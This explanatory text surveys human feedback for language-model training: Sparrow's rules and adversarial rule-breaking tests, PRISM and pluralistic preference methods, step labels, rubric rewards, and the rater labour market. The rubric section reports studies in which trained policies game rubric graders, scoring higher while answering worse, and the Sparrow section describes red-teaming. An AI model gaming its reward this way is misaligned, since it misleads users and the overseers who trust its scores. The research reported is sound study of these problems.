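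In the other task, each participant received one rule, tried to trick the model into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations, an average of about 630 per rule. The rules were mostly prohibitions. Some covered hostility, such as threats, insults and stereotypes, and others barred Sparrow from giving medical, legal or financial advice or pretending to have a human identity. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the researchers drew on earlier work on harmful language and consulted experts when writing the rules.

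Asking participants to provoke rule violations produces examples much sooner and with much less reading. If a chatbot broke a rule once in a thousand ordinary conversations, raters would need to read about 10,000 conversations to find ten examples.

DeepMind used these conversations to train a rule-conditional reward model, which reads a conversation together with the text of one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed that rule. A single model covers all the rules, so what it learns about insults can also help it recognize stereotypes. If a user asks how to invest some savings and Sparrow politely recommends a particular company, the model should give that reply a high score for the rule against threats and a low one for the rule against financial advice.

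### Combining rules with preferences

When Sparrow replied to a user, it generated eight candidates and chose the one with the highest combined score:

$$R = \sigma\big(r_{\text{pref}} - \bar r_{\text{pref}}\big)\times\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Here $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the candidate's preference score, $\bar r_{\text{pref}}$ is the average preference score, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the candidate follows rule $i$. The second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities over $n$ rules. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added the preference and rule rewards together instead of multiplying them.

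Suppose the investment tip scores 1 point above average on preference, which makes the first factor 0.73. It has a 5% chance of complying with the rule on financial advice and a 99% chance with each of the others. With five rules, the geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.54 and the combined score is 0.40. A reply of average appeal that has a 99% chance of following every rule scores $0.5 \times 0.99 \approx 0.50$, so it ranks higher. With 23 rules, however, the tip's geometric mean rises to 0.87 and its combined score to 0.64, so the tip ranks higher. Unless the developer changes the formula, each added rule reduces the effect of violating any single rule.

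After training, participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the original dialogue model. Participants also preferred Sparrow's answers to those of the baseline models. However, training did not reduce violations of every rule. DeepMind presented Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept. Because the results date from 2022 and come from attacks that paid participants wrote themselves, they are a poor guide to how well later models resist attacks.

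### Why one rule is easier to judge

A rater judging an answer as a whole has to notice its strengths and faults and decide how much each one matters. Two raters can notice the same things and still disagree because they weigh them differently. Asking about one rule removes most of this weighing. For example, a rater deciding only whether a reply gave financial advice can look for a recommendation and ignore the tone.

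Glaese and colleagues tested this by comparing questions about specific rules with a question about one general rule against harm. Raters agreed more about the specific rules (0.53) than about the general one (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Models also learned the specific judgments better, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the general rule. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen acceptable reply, so guessing gives 0.5.

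The advantage depends on how the rule is worded. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, asked 21 people to define respectful behaviour for a simulated agent that picked apples among its neighbors' orchards. Their definitions varied widely. One person might care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and another whether it helps to clear up garbage. A rule that told the agent to be respectful would look specific, but each rater would have to decide what it meant. Blair and colleagues built a separate reward model from each person's explanations, and these models captured the definitions more accurately than their baseline systems.

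### What a list of rules leaves out

Sparrow's rule reward model could penalize only harms that somebody had written down. The preference model might catch others, but only if raters disliked them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published the same year, depended on its written principles in the same way.

Some harms also appear only across many conversations, so raters who see one conversation at a time cannot detect them. If a chatbot writes 100 stories about nurses and makes every nurse a woman, the pattern is biased even though no single story breaks a rule against stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues found biases of this kind, which they call distributional, even though Sparrow had learned to follow the rules.

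The list also reflected a narrow group of people. DeepMind's researchers chose the rules, the raters all lived in the United Kingdom, and Sparrow worked only in English. DeepMind called the rules preliminary and said a better set would need input from experts and from a wide range of users and affected groups.

### PRISM and the people behind the ratings

In late 2023, a team led from Oxford collected ratings that could be traced to particular kinds of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant had up to six conversations: two on any subject, two about their own values and two about something controversial where they lived.

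| Stage | What participants rated | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | How important qualities such as factuality or creativity are in a language model | Strongly disagree to strongly agree |
| First turn | Up to four answers, each from a different model | Terrible to perfect |
| Later turns | Two answers from the model they had rated highest | Terrible to perfect |
| After each conversation | How well that model did on each quality, and how much the quality had influenced their choice | Very poorly to very well; very unimportant to very important |

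Participants in PRISM rated answers with a slider. Kirk and colleagues recorded its position as a number but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on earlier scores. They chose scores over comparisons because scores also show how strongly someone prefers an answer, but they acknowledge that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. Unlike DeepMind, they gave no guidelines on what counts as a good answer. Participants also wrote about their own values and commented on each conversation.

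Participants in PRISM earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to £10.50 per person and about £15,750 in total, before platform fees and the researchers' own time. The dataset contains 68,371 scored answers, so each score cost about 23 pence, including the surveys and written comments. The scores were cheap partly because nobody had to check facts or meet a standard of agreement, and because the models were told to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer.

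Participants agreed far more about the importance of some qualities than others. They rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread. When they rated whether a model should reflect their own values, the average was 54 and scores spread widely on both sides. Participants' survey answers were also only weakly related to the reasons they gave for choosing particular model responses, so a developer who asked people for general principles could end up with a different model from one who asked them to judge responses.

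### How preferences varied

The ranking of the 21 models changed with the topic and the participants. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

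These changes are hard to interpret. Participants chose their own topics, so people in different regions were not judging the same answers. Random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings, which suggests that chance explains some of the regional changes. But Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed within clusters of prompts on the same subject, such as a cluster about whether God exists, with prompts from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

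Participants gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to responses with phrases identifying the model as only an AI. These and other features that had little to do with values, such as length and formatting, explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

Kirk and colleagues also measured how well a model chosen by one group suits other people. They repeatedly drew groups from the representative samples and let each group pick the model it rated highest on average. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. In the US sample, models chosen by groups of 100 white participants suited the population as a whole slightly better than models chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white participants less well.

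No choice of group would have satisfied most people. Even the most popular model in the US sample was a participant's favorite only 45% of the time when it appeared with at most three others. Four equally good models would each be the favorite 25% of the time, so the leader was clearly better than its rivals.

PRISM covers more of the world than the datasets described earlier, but its participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who still skewed white, Western and educated. The dataset shows where people differ, but Kirk and colleagues released it without training a new model on it, so they did not test how much a model could learn from those differences.

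### When the answers are too alike

The answers that raters could choose from turned out to be as important as the raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to differ in values, for instance one secular, one religious and one balanced. The fourth was an unedited answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

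Opinions within each country varied widely. But when 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of the models leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. That range covered only 41% of the participants. A sample of four answers from one model included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If all four answers are secular, a religious person cannot express a religious preference by choosing among them, and hiring more religious raters would not help.

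This limits what a developer can learn from PRISM. The researchers tried four standard training methods on its original answers, and none worked well for teaching a model traditional values or those that put security first. They then asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and all four training methods worked better. One model with this instruction gave more useful choices than ordinary sampling from 21 models.

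The Meta team that led this research used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per judgment, the comparisons would cost at least \$233,000. Raters explained their choice in 44% of cases. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can see how opinions on them differed.

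Hiring people with cultural knowledge can cost more. For *CARE* (2025), a dataset about cultural awareness, researchers paid native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese \$18 an hour, well above PRISM's £9.

*PLURAL* (2026) avoids collecting new ratings by using a language model to turn existing answers from the Integrated Values Survey into about 500,000 preference examples. The survey polled representative samples in 92 countries, and the examples cover 20 of them. Like training on existing pairs of morally worse and better texts, this method needs no new labels. Training on the survey examples reduced the gap between a model's answers and a country's survey profile by up to 27.7% compared with strong baselines. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' answers more representative of their national values. However, the survey respondents never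 saw the answers that their opinions helped to rank, and someone who calls religion very important may still not want a chatbot to bring it up.

### Three roles for a rater

How a developer should handle disagreement among raters depends on why it consulted them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. Under extension, raters try to give the answers that the designers would give. Under evidence, they help establish a fact or a community's opinion that the designers don't know. Under authority, they have a right to decide because they represent the people the system affects.

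| Role | Whom to choose | How to check answers | How to pool them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Against the designers' own labels | One label; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between raters | One label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement | Keep the share on each side |
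| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | A question of fairness; majority rule is the usual starting point |

Coyne uses InstructGPT as his example of extension, since OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers. He classes Sparrow under evidence, because whether a reply offers financial advice looks like a matter of fact. That classification fits the rule about insults less well, because what counts as insulting depends partly on the community, and a British panel is weak evidence about other places. DeepMind's researchers also wrote the rules, so they made the most important choices.

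A divided vote means something different when raters are judging a fact than when they are giving a community's view. If raters judge a factual claim independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of five raters will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, so a vote near 60 to 40 can be strong evidence for the majority's answer. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, a similar vote means that about four people in ten disagree with the majority, and asking more people will only measure that share more precisely.

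Coyne warns against mixing the roles. A company defeats the purpose of recruiting a representative panel if it then removes the members who disagree with its staff. He also warns that a company can appear less responsible for harm than it is by claiming to have deferred to the public while making the real decisions itself.

Authority requires the most of a developer, which must agree in advance to be bound by the result. PRISM does not meet that condition, because publishing a dataset obliges nobody to act on it. Coyne also thinks that designers may set the tone of their own product, but that representatives of the public should decide how a model handles political controversy. This division requires separate ratings for each kind of question, which is another argument for fine-grained feedback. It also leaves open how to weigh the answers against one another, and Coyne says that choice raises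 the same question of who should decide.

### A 60 to 40 split

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a user struggling with a loss. Sixty prefer a secular reply, and 40 prefer one that mentions the comfort of faith. Under majority vote, the developer records only that the secular reply won, as if all 100 had agreed.

With only this label, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap $\Delta$ grows, so the pair itself gives training no reason to stop widening the gap. If the developer keeps all 100 votes, the average loss is

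$$-0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$, or $\Delta = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The reward model now represents the split correctly, but reinforcement learning with a small $\beta$ can still erase it, as in the earlier example with a gap of 1.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the split by training several reward functions instead of one. For every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward functions that score one answer higher should match the share of people who prefer it. Here, five equally weighted functions would be enough, with three scoring the secular reply higher and two the religious one. Each function is used to train its own policy, and the system can pick a policy at random for each request. The table shows how often users would get the secular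 reply if the starting policy gave each reply half the time.

| Method | Secular reply at $\beta = 1$ | Secular reply at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, if training stops at a gap of 3 | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| All votes, one reward model | 60% | 98% |
| Five reward functions, each with a gap of 3 | 59% | 60% |

Halpern and colleagues measure the error of a set of reward functions as the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs. On this pair, a single function that prefers the secular reply has an error of $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$, and the set of five has an error of zero. They prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error a developer will accept. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time and train each on the remaining errors.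 In their experiments, the resulting sets had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve.

A system with such a set could also show the user several replies or let the user choose a policy. This seems more suitable than a random choice for someone in mourning, who might otherwise get the wrong kind of comfort. For a question of fact, reproducing the split would be a mistake, since 40% of users would get the wrong answer. Training and storing several policies also takes more compute and storage than having one.

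Keeping the votes does not by itself produce a better model. In *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ways of pooling the judgments of two to four experts on about 17,000 replies to people in distress. They used each version to train the same chatbot, and raters estimated how many people would find its replies helpful, on a scale from 1 to 5. The chatbot averaged 2.69 before training, 2.76 with majority labels, 2.75 with the raw vote shares, and 2.78 with a Bayesian method that smoothed the shares. These differences are small for a test of 100 replies, and the aim was to find replies that most people would accept, not to preserve the disagreement among experts.

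With two to four judgments per reply, a raw share is also a rough estimate. If the population divides 60 to 40, most members of a random panel of three will back the minority's choice 35% of the time. The standard error of the share is about 15 percentage points with ten raters and about 5 with 100. At a dollar per judgment, $100 buys either 100 votes on one pair or one vote on each of 100 pairs, and OpenAI mostly bought single votes for InstructGPT. Where several people have already judged an answer, keeping the split costs nothing more. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore urges developers to publish each rater's label, as Nvidia did in a later update to HelpSteer2.

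## Step labels, expert rubrics and the market for raters

People can usually agree on whether a line of algebra is correct, though they may never agree on how a chatbot should comfort someone in mourning. The difficulty in mathematics is finding raters who can follow the work. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI collected more than a million judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions.

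### Labels on single steps

A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of difficult competition questions. Raters working with Scale AI marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step was technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Raters knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution, because OpenAI did not want to bias them towards one method.

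At first, raters judged several possible next steps at every point, which meant reading a lot of repetitive text. OpenAI soon switched to complete solutions and let raters stop at the first wrong step. To qualify, raters had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and OpenAI mixed further test questions into their work.

The project produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After OpenAI dropped the test questions and unfinished tasks, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained, or roughly 11 per solution. OpenAI released the dataset as PRM800K.

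### Steps against final answers

OpenAI used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If a five-step solution has probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.90, its score is 0.17, because the fourth step is probably wrong. If all five probabilities were 0.97, the score would be 0.86. The product also penalizes length, since 20 steps at 0.97 each would score 0.54.

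The competing outcome reward model learned only whether a solution reached the right final answer. A program can check that, so this model needed no human labels. Lightman and colleagues compared the two by having each pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. With the process model choosing, 78.2% of 500 MATH problems were solved correctly. They also tried 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each:

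| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common final answer | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 72.9% |

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a second test with smaller models trained on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process model provided the labels instead. Step labels still gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. Step labels show where a solution went wrong and identify solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

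An earlier comparison on grade-school math problems had found little difference between the two kinds of label. Lightman and colleagues suggest that it used too few step labels for their advantage to appear. They used their own reward models only to choose among finished solutions and did not train a policy against either one, so their results are a weak guide to how reinforcement learning would turn out.

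### Choosing what to label

Most of the solutions OpenAI showed its raters had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process model. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so labeling it was likely to reveal something new. OpenAI retrained the model between rounds and used it to pick new solutions.

Testing this strategy with human labels was also too expensive. In the small-scale version, with a model as the labeler, choosing convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. If the same held for human labels, 800,000 chosen this way would be as useful as about 2.1 million chosen at random. The method depends on an easy way to tell that an answer is wrong, which most subjects other than mathematics lack.

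### How programs took over the work

Other researchers soon found ways to label steps without people. Math-Shepherd, as described in *MM-PRM* (2025), has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed after the third step but only one succeeds after the fourth, the fourth step is probably wrong. These labels are noisy, because a model can recover from a mistake or fail after a correct step. *ScalePRM* (2025) also removes the need for known answers by having a language model verify the steps.

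Many developers then dropped step rewards and trained on the final answer alone, using a program to check the mathematics or run the code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a step reward model is a learned judge that a policy can exploit. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit. Step rewards can also add computation, as in the earlier comparison by Singh and colleagues.

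These changes reduced the need for people to mark routine mathematics. Lambert writes that, apart from preferences, developers now use human data mainly for new prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Many of those tasks are in medicine, law or finance, where a program can't check the answer.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for a good answer to one prompt. An expert writes it once, and a language model called a grader, judge or verifier can then check any number of answers against it. Comparisons and step labels, by contrast, apply only to the answers the rater read.

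OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and drew on 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of physician-written rubric criteria at 48,000, or nearly ten per conversation. Rubrics for other professional work can be longer. *Rubricon* (2026) gives averages of 16.6 criteria for PRBench and 30.5 for ProfBench, two tests of professional reasoning.

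HealthBench is a test, but the same kind of rubric can supply a reward. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

One prompt in the training data of Gunjal and colleagues is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. The first shows the calculation and recommends all 780 units, while the second recommends 150 without a calculation and warns against going faster.

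| Criterion | Weight | Long, unsafe answer | Short, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows how to get 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |
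| Warns of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. The safe answer earns 2.6 points, for a score of 0.49. A strict grader gives the unsafe answer 2.0 points, for a score of 0.38. A lenient grader that accepts half of the fourth criterion gives the unsafe answer 2.7 points, for a score of 0.51, which is higher than the safe answer's score.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells expert data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In the version that worked best, the grader read the whole rubric and gave each answer one score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights.

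For one experiment they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Grader's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
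| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Giving the grader either a rubric or a reference answer raised the score by about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. Physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model derived from good answers, a result that goes against the commercial interest of a company that sells experts' time. However, deriving rubrics this way still requires a source of reference answers.

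Human criteria have a clearer advantage when a grader chooses between two answers. In *RubricBench* (2026), increasing the number of human-written criteria from two to eight raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 75.4% to 85.3%. Rubrics written by models included only 40% of the human criteria, and more compute did not close the gap. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues that experts notice practical distinctions that automatic methods miss, so a few expert rubrics can provide a strong training signal.

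Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with answer checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

### Meeting the criteria without answering better

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to supply the rewards and to grade the trained models, so some of the measured gain may reflect that model's mistakes. A later team at Scale AI, including several of the same researchers, tested for this by training models with a weak or a strong grader and having three leading models check the results (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

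With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose sharply while the checkers' scores soon levelled off. In training on medical questions, the share of newly passed criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% early on to 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders often gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient grader did in the acidosis example.

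A good grader did not solve the whole problem. On medical questions, the three checkers preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Experts can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. HealthBench's human-written rubrics have a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight on inclusion. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not retrain with a different balance.

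*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did change how the criteria were combined. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics in the usual way, which raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training had not used, such as whether an urgent referral is easy to find, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

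They argue that this happens because points are added up, which lets a policy that misses the crucial decision make up the points with easy extras. They propose grouping related criteria and giving a group no points unless the policy meets every criterion in it. Suppose that a hard criterion and an easy one each have a weight of 1, and that the policy meets them independently 10% and 90% of the time. Under addition, an equal improvement on either one is worth the same. In a group with a weight of 2, an improvement on the easy criterion is worth $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ times as much as under addition, and an improvement on the hard one $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ times as much, so the reward now favors improving on the hard one.

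With grouped criteria and an added condition that can void each group, the physicians' score recovered to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and the HealthBench score rose to 35.0. Other proposed remedies include leaving out random criteria at each training step (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) and repairing faulty rubrics before training (*RubricArmor*, 2026).

Ordinary rubric training worked much better for writing. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on WritingBench from 49.2 to 64.6, and two language-model judges that were not given the rubric almost always preferred the trained model. They also preferred it in dialogue, but by a smaller margin. These judges may favor long, polished text, though they preferred the untrained model on medical questions.

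### Who supplies the raters

Several companies recruit the people who write rubrics and judge answers. Scale AI supplied raters for InstructGPT and HelpSteer. Surge AI works for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting service for engineers and moved into training data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, discussed on the podcast Conversations with Tyler why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text (*Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*).

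Most published pay figures come from these companies, even when newspapers repeat them. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in September 2026 that an average AI trainer earns \$31 an hour, a figure Mercor compiled from three job sites. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, which draws on a New York Times report, gives Mercor's average as \$105. Mercor's website gives \$111, and Foody told Fast Company it was about \$125. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the independent job board AITraining.jobs, compares advertised rates across companies.

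| Work | Pay per hour | First source |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | \$12 to \$25 | Mercor's compilation |
| AI training in general | \$31 on average | Mercor's compilation |
| General tasks at Mercor | About \$50 | Press report |
| All work at Mercor | \$105 to \$125 on average | Mercor |
| Lawyers | \$60 to \$150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Physicians | \$110 to \$250 | Mercor's advertisements |
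| Management consultants and investment bankers | \$300 to \$500 | Surge's advertisements |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | \$24 to \$300, medians by company | Job board, December 4, 2026 |

Experts earn several times as much as general raters, although pay depends almost as much on the company as on the profession. For medicine and nursing, AITraining.jobs found a median of \$180 an hour at Handshake AI and \$37 at Invisible. By comparison, the \$1.65 tasks in Fine-Grained RLHF paid the equivalent of \$16.50 an hour. Advertisements can also overstate pay. According to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, one company promised Swedish speakers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn reported rates as low as €3.

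Foody told Fast Company that AI labs want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. Mercor, as a seller, benefits from this claim, but Lambert, writing from the buyer's side, also describes vendors as limited by supply.

Mercor's other figures suggest its contractors have plenty of spare time. Mercor says it pays them \$4 million a day, and press reports put their number at about 30,000. That comes to roughly \$930 each per week, or a little over eight hours at \$111 an hour. Some have other jobs and want only a few hours, while others describe waiting for work that doesn't come. The shortage is probably of particular specialists at particular times.

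### Buying a dataset

In Lambert's account, a data buyer must first get a vendor's attention. Vendors favor large customers and well-known labs, so a new buyer may have to wait, though vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. The buyer and vendor then agree on a long instruction document that sets priorities and covers difficult cases.

In the small contract described earlier, worth about \$500,000 over six weeks, the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. A team whose training system isn't ready by then must keep accepting judgments on answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks buyers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a finished model.

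He also reports that some vendors kept their promises only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms often forbid buyers from releasing the results openly, which helps explain why so few human preference datasets are public.

A \$500,000 contract would buy far fewer expert rubrics than ordinary judgments. Mercor's payments of \$4 million a day come to about \$1.46 billion a year, or 73% of the \$2 billion in annualized revenue that it reported in June 2026. If both figures are right, an expert who earns \$111 an hour costs the customer about \$152 an hour, and \$500,000 buys some 3,300 hours. One retail expert described later had between three and a half and eight hours for each rubric task. At that rate, the contract would yield roughly 400 to 900 rubrics, compared with the 50,000 to 500,000 ordinary judgments estimated earlier.

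Step labels would fall between the two. If a rater needs five minutes per solution, which is only a guess, labeling the 101,599 solutions behind PRM800K would take about 8,500 hours. At \$90 an hour, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents, raters' pay alone would be about \$760,000.

A grader can apply each rubric to thousands of answers, which makes the small number of rubrics less of a handicap. A rubric also stays useful longer than a comparison, because it describes the task rather than two answers from a particular model. It can still become outdated if the policy learns to fail in ways the rubric's author did not foresee.

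### Working conditions

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge and New York magazine. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, most under false names because they feared retaliation. One, called Katya, had worked on a Mercor project for two days when it stopped, and a supervisor later announced that it had ended. A similar project afterwards paid \$8 an hour less and also required workers to find questions that the model could not answer. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose during a project while pay and time limits fell.

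Other workers give similar accounts. The screenwriter Fowler, whose essay Longreads recommended, was hired for and dismissed from seven projects at four companies between February and April 2026. A communications expert told the Turkish news site Bianet that her client cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of workers. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, and she received no pay for the time she spent watching the screen for new tasks.

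Mercor requires its contractors to install Insightful, a program that tracks their time. A television writer told Dzieza that it recorded everything he did on his computer and that the company could deduct time it considered unproductive. He began switching the program off to read instructions and finish slow tasks, so he wasn't paid for that work.

Mercor says the software keeps records of hours accurate and stops contractors from using AI to do the work. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that Mint republished in January 2026, that the company had caught some people doing so. Mercor also says it gives as much notice as it can when projects are cancelled. When an academic objected that her contract seemed to claim rights to all her papers, the company replied that the contract covered only material she chose to use in a project.

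Some contractors are satisfied with the work. A former car journalist told the Wall Street Journal that judging AI-written news articles had improved his own writing, and a lawyer called the work rewarding. A physician told Fast Company that his hourly pay matched what he earned as a doctor.

Several disputes have reached the courts. According to Bianet, workers sued Mercor in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots. That month, Scale agreed to pay \$12.5 million to settle claims over employment status, unpaid waiting time, monitoring and psychological harm. Surge faces claims that it withheld wages and wrongly classed workers as contractors.

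These conditions can also affect the quality of the data. The retail expert had to write problems that a model would fail to solve, and the time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her problem too hard for them, and had another chatbot make the result sound human. Employees of the data companies told Dzieza they constantly try to filter out such work.

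## Second Thoughts and learning from edits without new labels

Developers don't need to hire raters if the judgments they want already exist. *Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method built on pairs of good and bad responses that earlier researchers had collected. Liu, Jia and colleagues objected that other approaches need special human supervision, such as fine-grained ratings, that is often costly and missing from many datasets about values.

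Second Thoughts made this objection before Fine-Grained RLHF existed. The four papers it cited as examples, including the InstructGPT paper, all used reward models trained on comparisons. The objection therefore applied to collecting new human judgments of any kind.

Second Thoughts teaches a language model to correct a text through a series of small edits. Liu and colleagues wanted a model that could recover when a conversation already contained something offensive, whether the user or the model had written it. Such text easily disrupts a model that has only learned to imitate good answers.

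### Three datasets of better and worse responses

For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers an average of more than \$15 an hour to write seven-sentence stories. Each worker chose one of three moral norms and then described a situation, a character's goal, a moral and an immoral way of reaching it, and the consequence of each. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie and can either walk her on a leash for an hour or let her run loose. Workers had to avoid loaded words such as "steal" when describing the actions, so that a model couldn't tell moral actions from immoral ones by vocabulary alone. Emelin and colleagues kept 12,000 of about 14,000 stories, although Liu and colleagues give the dataset's size as 20,000.

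*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (MIC; Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains 38,000 replies from three chatbots to questions from Reddit. For each reply, three people each wrote a relevant rule of thumb, such as "Breaking the law is wrong", and recorded whether the reply agreed with it. Each also estimated how many people worldwide would accept the rule, rated how serious breaking it would be from 1 (fine) to 5 (worst), and wrote a new answer that was neutral or followed the rule.

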